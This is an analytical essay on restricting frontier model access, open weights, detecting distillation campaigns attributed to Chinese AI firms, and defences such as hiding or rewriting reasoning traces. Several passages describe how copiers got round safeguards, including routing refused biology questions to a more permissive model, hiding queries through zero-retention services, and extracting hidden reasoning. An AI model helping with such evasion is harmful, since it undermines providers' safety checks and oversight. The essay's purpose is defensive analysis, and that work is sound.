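Restricting access to a new model gives defenders time to patch before attackers have a comparable one, which is the purpose of Project Glasswing. It also makes copying harder to hide. Epoch AI originally estimated that R1's fine-tuning set contained 6.4 billion tokens. Buying that many output tokens from Fable 5.2, at $40 per million, would cost about $256,000, which a Chinese AI company can easily afford. Anthropic has found networks of around 5,000 fake accounts. If a copier split the purchase across that many, each account would buy only 1.3 million tokens, for about $51, and would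 look ordinary. If only 100 organisations had access and the copier controlled one of them, that customer would have to buy all 6.4 billion tokens. A large company might use that many for legitimate reasons, but an investigator would have only 100 customers to check.

A restricted launch also lets the developer learn from its mistakes while they are easier to correct. If a dangerous ability is discovered in the second month, a provider with 100 customers can contact all of them and change their access, while one that has published the weights can only warn people.

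### The case against restricting access

The most practical objection to restrictions is that they leave out people who need the model for defence. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports OpenAI's complaint that the GPT-5.6 arrangement kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Foreign defenders were at a particular disadvantage that summer. When Anthropic began restoring access to Mythos 5 at the end of June, it started with a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to readmit the others. Letting organisations apply, as Anthropic now does, is fairer than inviting a few, but a volunteer who maintains a small software library may never apply.

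Restricting access also concentrates power. A few companies, sometimes with the government, decide who may use the most capable systems, and they can favour large firms they already know. The developer keeps full use of the model for its own research and business. A long pause on general release increases this advantage, because the company may benefit from the model for months before anyone else can. Anthropic's 14-day wait reduces it only slightly.

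Lost revenue matters too, partly because companies may abandon a precaution that costs too much. Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Yet the company's shares rose by about 7% after the November announcement, according to Nolan. One day's share price is weak evidence of lost sales, but the rise suggests that investors did not expect serious damage. Selling a filtered version also brings in some of the revenue that a company would lose by fully restricting the release.

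Finally, fewer outsiders can test a restricted model. Amazon's discovery prompted Anthropic to improve Fable 5's safeguards, and a wide release gives more people a chance to find such problems. A company can partly make up for this by inviting testers. Anthropic has started a reward programme for people who report jailbreaks in Fable 5, and has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. But a company is unlikely to invite its harshest critics, and a small group of evaluators can't try everything that thousands of customers would.

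These objections mostly concern how long a restriction lasts and who chooses the users. A two-month preview with published entry criteria would avoid much of the harm. The objections are stronger against a company that keeps its best model to itself indefinitely, or a government that approves each customer privately.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights has benefits that no API fully matches. Outside researchers can examine the model's internal calculations, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on the same model. Several of the distillation experiments described earlier used open-weight Qwen and Llama models as students. Through an API, researchers can do only what the provider permits, and the provider may change the filters or withdraw the model during a study.

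Open weights also encourage competition. Any company with suitable chips can host the model, so customers can change suppliers without changing models, and a start-up doesn't need a potential rival's permission to build on it. Open weights are the most direct remedy for concentrated power, because neither the developer nor a government can later cut off someone who already has them.

Privacy is another advantage. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patients' records to anyone. Providers of closed models need records of customers' activity to detect misuse, and FoxxeLabs reports that Fable 5 launched with mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, including some that contained internal code and live credentials from major Chinese companies. Customers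 who ran Moonshot's published weights themselves would have avoided this.

The case against open weights is that the developer permanently gives up every control over the model. Users can even train away the model's refusals. The developer also has to decide on release before anyone knows everything the model can do, and later techniques may bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed.

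How much harm a release adds depends on what people can already download. If an equally capable hacking model is already public, withholding a second one does little to stop attackers but prevents researchers and businesses from using it. Withholding the first model with a new dangerous ability prevents far more harm. However, developers can abuse this argument. If each releases a model slightly more capable than the last and argues that it adds little risk, the total increase in risk may be large. Comparing each new model with what was public a year earlier, as well as with the latest rival, would show this increase.

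A developer can also publish weights after a delay. Many research projects, small businesses and hospitals can manage with a model that is a year old. By then the developer will know more about how people have used it through the API, and defenders will have had time to prepare. Delay is a sensible compromise for a model with hacking skills, since people can patch software. It is less convincing for a model that can help with biological weapons, because a year may not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

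### Facts that should settle the choice

Testers should first establish what a new model adds to tools that anyone can already get. To do this, they should measure its dangerous abilities with the filters off and compare them with those of the best open-weight model. Comparing the model only with the developer's previous product could make an ordinary capability look alarming. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks likewise gives a low score to anything that widely available tools can already do. If the model adds nothing dangerous, the developer has little security reason to restrict it, but may still keep the weights closed for commercial reasons.

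If it does add something dangerous, the choice between general and vetted access depends on whether filters can separate harmful requests from useful ones. The developer needs to measure how often skilled testers get past the filters and how often the filters block honest work. General access makes sense if the filters stop most attacks and block few customers. Where the same request could lead to a medicine or a poison, as with the venom atlas, vetted access is the better choice because the developer has to know who is asking.

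The length of a restriction should depend on what defenders can do before it ends. If a model finds flaws in widely used software, the developer can ask the software's maintainers how long they need to fix them, and widen access once the important patches are out. If defenders have no realistic countermeasure, a short preview only postpones the danger, and the developer should keep the restriction until a countermeasure exists or an equivalent model becomes public.

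How well vetted access works also depends on whom the developer wants to keep out. It can stop small groups, but not a state that can steal the weights. It does little against commercial copying if competitors can train their own models almost as well on the outputs of a slightly older model that anyone can pay to use.

Finally, the developer should find out who would go without the model and what they could use instead. A company denied a better coding assistant can usually keep using its old one. But a power company whose attackers have a comparable model may have no adequate substitute, so it should be among the first to get access.

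## Checking customers and detecting large-scale copying

A provider that sells access to a model has to work out which customers are using the model's answers to train a competing model. Copiers send much the same requests as other customers, often through another business that hides their identity. American providers have traced several very large copying campaigns to named Chinese companies, but they have found it harder to stop these campaigns than to trace them.

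### Who stands between the provider and the user

CNAS sorts evidence of copying into four kinds of signal: prompt (what the user requests), identity (who holds and pays for the account), network (where the request comes from) and behavioural (how the account is used over time). A developer that sells directly through its own API can see nearly all of these, but many requests reach a model through an intermediary.

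| Intermediary | What it can see | What it gains by acting against copying |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) | Nearly everything sent to the models it hosts | Little, because it sells many developers' models, including those of accused Chinese firms |
| Commercial routing service, such as OpenRouter | The user's account and requests | Little, because it earns more from more requests, though it needs continued access to American models |
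| Routing software that users run themselves, such as LiteLLM | Everything, but only the user sees it | Nothing, if the user is the copier |
| Unauthorised reseller | Anything from almost nothing to the full text | Nothing, because it sells concealment |

A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, sends requests to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of them. Amazon promises these customers that it will not share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. The promise appeals to businesses with confidential data, but it keeps evidence of copying from the developer, which has the strongest reason to look for it. CNAS adds that contracts between developers and cloud companies can leave it unclear which of them should prevent copying.

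Routing services give a software company one connection to many models, so it can send each request to whichever is cheapest or best. The provider then sees the routing service's credentials and network address instead of the user's. The service may also spread one user's requests over several providers, so that no provider sees the total. Its records would connect those requests to the user, but it has no obligation to share them. OpenRouter offers an optional setting that limits requests to models whose developers permit distillation. This helps honest users comply but does not hinder others, who can leave it off.

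Unauthorised resellers, known as transfer stations, mainly serve people in China, where Anthropic does not sell Claude. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes their business, drawing on research by Zilan Qian. Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, and get discounts of as much as 70% to 90% off the official price. Resellers can afford these discounts partly because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk and split one subscription among several people. Some cheat by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheaper one. They also sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers.

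Those sales make copying harder for providers to detect. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. Ordinary users had written the prompts, so nothing in them would have looked like copying. A provider can stop this kind of copying only by finding the reseller. MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect conversations for training.

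### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting the 16 million exchanges described earlier through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek targeted reasoning, grading and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions. Moonshot targeted reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that can operate a computer. MiniMax targeted coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

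OpenAI and Google also reported attacks that month, as Lawfare noted. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning, but did not say who was responsible. OpenAI, which had been warning about the problem since early 2025, said copiers changed their methods as it added protections. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

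Anthropic next accused Alibaba. In a 10 June letter to two US senators, it said people affiliated with Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. In September Anthropic published larger figures for Alibaba and accused several other companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Main targets |
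|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning traces, grading, hacking skills |
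| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding sessions, grading |

These campaigns total about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the periods differ too much for a precise comparison, but Alibaba alone collected more than nine times as many exchanges as the three companies in the February disclosure combined. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to help train three versions of its Qwen models.

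Three of the companies sent their own customers' conversations to Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on some customers' requests and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Xiaomi answered its customers itself but later replayed their sessions through Claude to produce training data. It had offered one of its models free for a trial period, and most of the copying began just as that period was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to attract conversations worth replaying.

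The US government's fullest account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It adds the Chinese developer StepFun to the accused companies, and GPT, Gemini and Grok to the models allegedly copied. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

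Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both models came out after mid-2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5 appeared, and Fable 5 was unavailable for about two weeks in between. That was enough time for some late fine-tuning, but hardly enough for Fable 5 to have shaped most of the model.

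### How the accused replied

The companies have said very little. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reports that none of the six companies in the September advisory immediately replied to requests for comment.

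In July, China's commerce ministry responded for the Chinese companies, rejecting the claim that they had distilled American models and adding that distillation is widespread in both countries (available in English as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The second point is true but does not answer the accusation, which concerns fake accounts and broken terms of service. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI industry.

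Others have questioned the accusers' motives. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told a Chinese state newspaper that American companies were trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime. When US officials first made claims about Kimi K3 in July, researchers in several countries objected that there was no evidence for them, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

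Outsiders still can't examine the logs behind the accusations, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making them. But its account is specific, and two other American developers have reported similar activity, so the evidence that large-scale copying took place is good. There is much weaker evidence that copying was the core of these companies' strategy, because the number of exchanges does not show how much a model improved. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the government's awareness is also inferred, since the advisory presents no direct evidence of it.

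### Identity checks

A provider can first try to stop copiers at sign-up by asking for a phone number and a payment card, refusing connections from countries it does not serve, and requiring an identity document with a live picture of the applicant's face. Anthropic asks for further proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts whose holders don't supply it. It has also tightened checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, the kinds it says copiers most often set up fraudulently.

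Identity checks show who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Resellers forge documents, and Uren says that when forgeries fail, agents travel to poor countries to recruit real people to pass the check in person. Copiers also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. The provider has already verified these companies, so checking them again won't reveal the theft unless the check includes asking whether they recognise the traffic.

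Identity checks can still make copying more expensive. Suppose a new verified identity costs a reseller $50. The copier in the earlier example spent about $256,000 on tokens through 5,000 accounts, or $51 per account. The identities would add $250,000 and almost double the total cost. With 500 accounts, the identities would cost only $25,000, but the copier would have to buy $512 worth of tokens through each account, which would make the accounts easier to notice. Identity checks therefore work best when a provider also monitors how much each account uses.

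Resellers' prices suggest that the checks have not yet made access scarce. CNAS found one large reseller that lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. The regional ban may help copiers hide, because it sends many honest Chinese users to the same resellers. Those users' payments also keep the resellers in business. Selling to verified individuals in China would leave fewer honest users among the resellers' customers, but it would also give up a restriction that Anthropic maintains for national security reasons.

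### Four kinds of signal

Signals in the prompts are the hardest for an intermediary to remove, because the request has to reach the model in readable form. Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and a provider can search for it once it knows the wording. Subtler prompts look harmless individually, such as Anthropic's example of one that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. They become suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

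Some copying uses prompts with no unusual wording. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) describes a method in which a copier sends the same prompts to the teacher and the student, and trains a third model to tell their answers apart. The student then learns to write answers that the third model mistakes for the teacher's. The prompts can be about anything, so prompt signals usually need to be combined with the other kinds of signal.

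Identity signals include similar registration details, payment methods shared by several accounts, and account age. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods. Stolen keys and bought identities make these signals less useful.

Network signals show whether a connection comes from an office, a home or a data centre, and whether its location matches the account's stated country. Most of the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. But resellers can route requests through home connections and the big cloud companies. These also carry legitimate traffic, so a provider that blocked every suspicious address would cut off many honest customers.

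Providers can look for signs of copying in how accounts behave over time. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, as if a single stream of work were being split among them. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately, personal subscriptions with the throughput of a large company, and unusually heavy use for the price of a plan. A sudden move to a newly released model can also be a sign, although enthusiastic customers do the same.

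### Two campaigns, two volumes

The obvious behavioural signal is the number of requests. At its peak, Alibaba conducted nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts:

3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 860 exchanges per account per day

A person typing questions would not reach 500 exchanges a day, but a programmer whose coding agent calls the model for every small step might. A limit of 500 a day would therefore catch Alibaba's accounts but also annoy some of the provider's best customers.

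Moonshot's traffic looked very different. In one ten-day period it sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through its 5,380 accounts:

300,000 ÷ (5,380 × 10) ≈ 5.6 requests per account per day

That is fewer than many casual users send. No sensible volume limit would catch these accounts unless Moonshot had divided the work very unevenly. The prompts would not have looked suspicious either, because they came from real people with real questions. The accounts look like a single customer sending 30,000 requests a day only when an investigator links them.

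A company can also vary how much it uses each account. Anthropic's June letter implies that Alibaba's accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day, a small fraction of the later peak. A detector tuned to that peak would have missed most of the earlier traffic.

### Why most alarms can be false

Providers combine many weak signals using classifiers that estimate the probability that an account or set of requests belongs to a copying campaign. Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when copying is rare.

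Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 10,000 of them are copying. Its classifier catches 95% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 9,500 copiers, but also 99,900 of the 9,990,000 honest accounts. Only 9,500 of the 109,400 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, if s is the share of copiers the classifier catches, f the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags and p the share of accounts that are copying:

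Share of alarms that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Banning every flagged account would punish more than ten honest customers for each copier. Checking the 109,400 alarms by hand, at ten minutes each, would take more than 18,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work.

Raising the detection rate above 95% hardly helps. Even if the classifier caught every copier, about 91% of the accounts it flagged would still be honest. Reducing false alarms makes much more difference. For half of the flagged accounts to be copiers, the provider would have to cut the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags from 1% to about 0.095%.

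The provider can also require an account to fail a second test before acting. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, 9,025 copiers and 999 honest accounts fail both. About 90% of the accounts that fail both tests are then copiers, and the provider catches only slightly fewer copiers than with one test. In practice, the mistakes often coincide. For example, a start-up that runs large automated tests through a routing service may look suspicious for its volume, its prompts and its network address.

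These error rates are invented for illustration. Anthropic does not give the real ones for its distillation classifiers. A buyer or regulator who hears that a classifier is 95% accurate should ask how many legitimate accounts it flags and how common copying is among the accounts it examines.

### From accounts to organisations

Banning accounts one by one does little if a reseller has replacements ready. In February, Anthropic described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. The company therefore tries to link accounts to an organisation so it can act against all of them together.

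To attribute a campaign, investigators first look for details the accounts share, such as network addresses, software settings and payment methods, and then for something that ties the group to a real company. Information attached to the requests led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems, which is better evidence than one provider's logs.

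Attribution is less certain when companies share resellers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that attributes all of an account's requests to one company could overstate that company's copying or blame the reseller's innocent customers. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but an outside auditor with access to the logs could check how it divided traffic from shared accounts.

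### Blocking, and how much gets out first

When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a copying campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. Providers need to act quickly because a large campaign can collect billions of tokens within hours. Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges a day comes to 28 to 75 billion tokens, using Lambert's estimate of 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, it could have collected as much text as R1's 6.4-billion-token fine-tuning set in about two to five hours. Much of the text may have been repeated or useless, but weekly reviews of alarms are clearly too slow.

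Identifying who is copying a model does not guarantee that the copying will stop. By 10 June, Anthropic had identified Alibaba as responsible and counted 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June. It later put the total for May to July at over 151 million. Unless investigators had initially missed a lot of the earlier traffic, most of the copying happened after Anthropic knew who was responsible. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

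A provider may have a good reason to wait before blocking accounts it suspects of copying. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and so learned how such a campaign develops from data collection to launch. Copiers who are banned immediately know they have been detected, and they can experiment until they find out what gave them away. But they collect more training data each day the provider waits. The provider can limit the loss by slowing the suspected accounts while it investigates, or by making their outputs less useful for training.

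Uren expects any measure short of a complete ban on access to have limited effect, because reselling is too profitable. He is probably right that the resale market will survive, but a developer protecting a few months' commercial lead may only need to make copying slower, smaller and more expensive. Detection is much less useful for keeping a dangerous skill from small groups, since it often comes after a copier has collected enough data to teach the skill to a model that anyone can download.

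### When copiers move to another provider

Better defences at one company can send copiers elsewhere, as happened with Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills, mentioned earlier. Its researchers built hacking exercises from public collections of software flaws. After Fable's safeguards spoiled their results, they had another American company's best model solve the exercises and used Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

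Each company's logs would have shown only part of the copying. The other developer would have seen someone solving security exercises, as students and professionals do every day, while Anthropic would have seen someone marking them. The copier also needed only one weaker model from each company, so a provider that strengthens the safeguards on its newest model but neglects its older ones still sells copiers an easy alternative.

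In a similar case in biology, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to American models. The developer built it to send a competitor's more permissive model any sensitive questions that Claude would refuse. Before releasing an update, the developer ran a test that failed if any of those questions reached Claude. Anthropic would no longer have seen the most worrying questions and could have mistaken their absence for success.

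Copiers who switch providers have to adapt their software and may have to settle for a weaker teacher model. Zhipu's loss was probably modest, since it could still use another frontier company's leading model. A provider should therefore ask its competitors whether their traffic has risen before it counts a fall in its own as a reduction in copying.

### Sharing signals

Providers can detect copying campaigns that are split across several companies by sharing what they observe. Suppose a copier sends 9,000 similar prompts a day, divided equally among three companies that each investigate a pattern only when it reaches 5,000 prompts a day. Each company receives 3,000, so none of them investigates. If they pool their counts, the campaign exceeds the threshold on the first day.

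They can do this without showing each other customers' prompts. CNAS proposes that they exchange hashes, short codes calculated from text. The same text always produces the same hash, but nobody can simply reverse the calculation to recover the text. Technology companies already share hashes of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism so that each can remove copies the others have found. If two AI companies record matching hashes, they may be seeing parts of the same campaign.

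An ordinary hash changes entirely when one character of the text changes, so copiers who vary their prompts would avoid a match. Providers could use hashes that stay similar when texts are similar, but these reveal more about the original text and produce more false matches. It is therefore useful to share information about accounts and networks as well.

CNAS considers the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that published the brief on distillation, a plausible place for this work. Its members have already begun to share information. But xAI was not a member in June, although the NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies copied its Grok models, among others. CNAS also wants the forum to admit routing services such as OpenRouter, which can link a request to a user. Cloud companies would also have to take part, because otherwise members could not monitor a large share of the traffic.

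Reports shared by other companies helped Anthropic attribute the February campaigns. The advisory calls for much wider cooperation but, as SecureWorld notes, doesn't specify who should organise it or what legal protection participants would have. Uncertainty about antitrust and communications law also slows cooperation between companies. Intelligence agencies could provide information that no company can see, such as who owns a reseller.

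Sharing warnings can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a start-up and the others act on the warning, the start-up may lose access to every leading model within a day. A shared warning should prompt each company to look at its own evidence. The forum should also record who supplied the warning and allow it to be withdrawn.

### Privacy, zero retention and wrongly blocked customers

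Detection requires providers to keep and sometimes read customers' data. While tracing the campaigns, Anthropic's investigators saw surveillance records from Chengdu, working passwords for a Russian government database, and the names and contact details of hundreds of Xiaomi's users. These people had not chosen to deal with Anthropic; Chinese developers had passed on their conversations. The investigation exposed this serious breach of privacy, but it also shows that a provider's staff can learn a great deal from its logs.

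Some businesses buy zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want it. A classifier can still examine each request as it arrives, but investigators cannot compare it with earlier requests.

The virology platform exploited this gap by using a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-retention arrangements. Anthropic has concluded that, for advanced biology, it needs some data retention and evidence about the user's institution.

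For most other work, a provider could compromise by deleting the text but keeping daily totals and hashes for a few weeks. These would reveal a sudden surge of similar prompts without preserving a patient's notes. The provider could also reserve zero retention for customers who prove their identity and agree not to resell access. Intermediaries that want zero retention for their own customers could agree to look for copying themselves.

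The harm to wrongly blocked customers is more immediate. The SecureWorld analysis notes that a detector can easily flag a large company's normal use or a benchmarking project as a copying campaign. Other customers likely to be wrongly blocked are universities where thousands of people share one network address, and travellers who connect through a privacy service. If someone steals a company's API key and uses it for copying, the company may lose its service.

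Asking flagged customers for more information before banning them reduces the harm to honest ones. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 99,900 honest accounts. If the provider asked all of them to verify their identity and 95% did so, about 5,000 would lose access instead of 99,900. Some copiers would also pass, so the provider would need to keep watching the accounts that it cleared. Customers who fail the check should be able to appeal to a person who can see why the system flagged them. An instant ban is easier to justify for a day-old account than for a hospital that has used the service for two years. The provider should phone the hospital first.

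## Making a model's outputs harder to train on

Providers can't identify everyone who copies their models, so researchers have looked for ways to make a model's outputs less useful as training data. Ideally, customers would get correct, clear answers, but a student model trained on those answers would learn very little.

Making outputs harder to train on conflicts with keeping them useful to customers. A worked solution that helps a person follow an argument also gives a student model a good example to imitate. Rewording the solution doesn't prevent this, because the student model still learns from the content, and removing some of the content takes it away from customers too. A defence therefore has to exploit some difference between what customers need and what a student model learns from. For example, many customers want only the final answer to a mathematics problem, while a student model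 learns mostly from the working.

*DistillGuard* measures the conflict with two numbers:

Distillation effectiveness = student's score with the defence ÷ student's score without it

Cost to customers = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence ÷ teacher's score without it)

A provider wants both to be low. If a defence cuts the student's score from 60% to 30% and the teacher's from 80% to 76%, the effectiveness is 0.5 and the cost is 0.05.

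### Hiding or summarising the reasoning

The provider's software can return a reasoning model's answer without its trace, or with a summary in place of the full trace. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers of GPT, Claude and Gemini models receive summaries.

Withholding all of the reasoning protects it much better than releasing a summary. Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, used open-weight Qwen3 models as teachers, so they could record the full reasoning traces, and trained a Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion parameters. Their averages across mathematics and programming tests imply that a student trained on summaries achieved about 77% of the score of one trained on full traces, while a student trained on answers alone achieved about 46%.

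That matches the loss on mathematics in *DistillGuard*, mentioned earlier. But removing the reasoning in that experiment also cut the teacher's score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the reasoning from a finished solution should not change its final answer, so the filter may have deleted or garbled many of the answers too. If so, the student trained on damaged examples, and the experiment overstates how much removing the reasoning protects the model.

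A copier can also recover much of the loss by continuing to train. Most tests measure the student model straight after fine-tuning, but a company building a competitive model would normally then use reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues applied both steps to Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics problems, comparing a student fine-tuned on the teacher's full traces with one fine-tuned on only the summaries and answers any customer receives. The second student was behind after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap on the two harder tests. They got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

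This makes sense if distillation helps mainly by enabling the student to find some correct solutions. Reinforcement learning then makes the student produce those solutions more reliably, so the original examples don't have to be very good. In the same study, fine-tuning on full traces before reinforcement learning raised the Llama student's average on the two harder tests from about 16% to 21.5%. Fine-tuning on summaries instead produced almost the same gain. However, all the students that went through both stages had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the tests covered only mathematics. The result may not hold for a much larger model learning to do long programming tasks.

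According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), researchers recovered hidden reasoning from several providers' models in 2026, and the providers have since changed their systems so the same attacks no longer work.

Hiding the reasoning makes a model less useful to honest customers. A mathematician who receives a proof with steps missing has to reconstruct them, and a programmer is less likely to see where the model misunderstood a request. Outside auditors lose a possible warning of misbehaviour, such as a trace in which a model plans to cheat on a test. A trace may not show how the model really reached its answer, as Lu and colleagues point out, but it can still be useful evidence. The provider can keep full traces for its own monitoring and let vetted auditors read them, though the auditors then depend on the provider's permission. Besides making copying harder,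 summaries can keep passwords and API keys in a trace from reaching the customer.

### Rewriting the reasoning

Instead of removing a trace, a provider can have another model rewrite it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, searched for an instruction that would keep the final answer correct but spoil the trace as training data. The search repeats four steps:

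1. An optimiser model proposes several rewriting instructions, based on how well earlier ones worked.
2. A rewriting model applies each instruction to the teacher's solutions to 100 problems.
3. Three small stand-in students train on the rewritten solutions, and the researchers measure how much less accurate they are than students trained on the originals.
4. The average loss of accuracy becomes the instruction's score, which the optimiser uses in the next round.

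After five rounds, the best instruction for the rewriter was to restate the reasoning in obscure, formal and densely technical language. The provider then applies this instruction to every response.

The teacher in the main test was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and the rewriter had 120 billion. The students were different models from the stand-ins, and each student trained on one response per question, with about 5,200 questions for GSM8K.

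| Student | Test | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | GSM8K | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | GSM8K | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama, 1 billion | MATH | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama, 3 billion | MATH | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | MATH | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

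The paper's headline reduction of "up to 61.3%" is the Qwen student's fall from 74.9% to 13.6%, measured in percentage points. The rewritten traces were hardly more useful to the students than no traces. Asking the teacher to write obscurely from the start had almost no effect, so the separate rewriting step was necessary.

The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the much larger rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A frontier provider has no stronger model to do this, but the method still works without one, although its effect is smaller. When the rewriter was the same size as the teacher, the larger Llama student's score fell to 30.2%, compared with 8.6% when the rewriter was much larger. When the teacher and rewriter both had 120 billion parameters, the student's score fell from 54.5% to 19.9%, and the teacher's accuracy barely changed.

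Ma and colleagues tested two ways the copier could adapt, which were running the traces through a small paraphrasing program and giving more weight to the most informative steps. Both made the student model worse. The researchers did not test having a capable model turn the jargon back into plain language, which is an obvious response, or adding reinforcement learning.

Customers would probably dislike the rewritten text more than the quality scores suggest. An AI judge gave it 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the originals, but someone trying to learn algebra would get little help from reasoning written to confuse non-specialists. An auditor would be reading reasoning that the provider had deliberately obscured. The provider would also have to run a second model on every response, which adds cost and delay. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes changing only the few parts of a trace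 that matter most for training, so that the rest stays coherent and the change is harder to notice.

### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can also influence the text as the model generates it. A model often has several acceptable next tokens, and *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) favours those that would most degrade a student model trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which student the copier will use, so it substitutes a small proxy model. Before serving any customers, it calculates the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights would most increase the proxy's loss on a chosen task, such as mathematics. This direction is the gradient, g. The provider keeps two copies of the proxy, one with its normal weights θ and one with slightly damaged weights θ + εg, where ε is a very small number. For each possible next token, it compares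 how likely the two copies consider it:

Δ = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)] / ε

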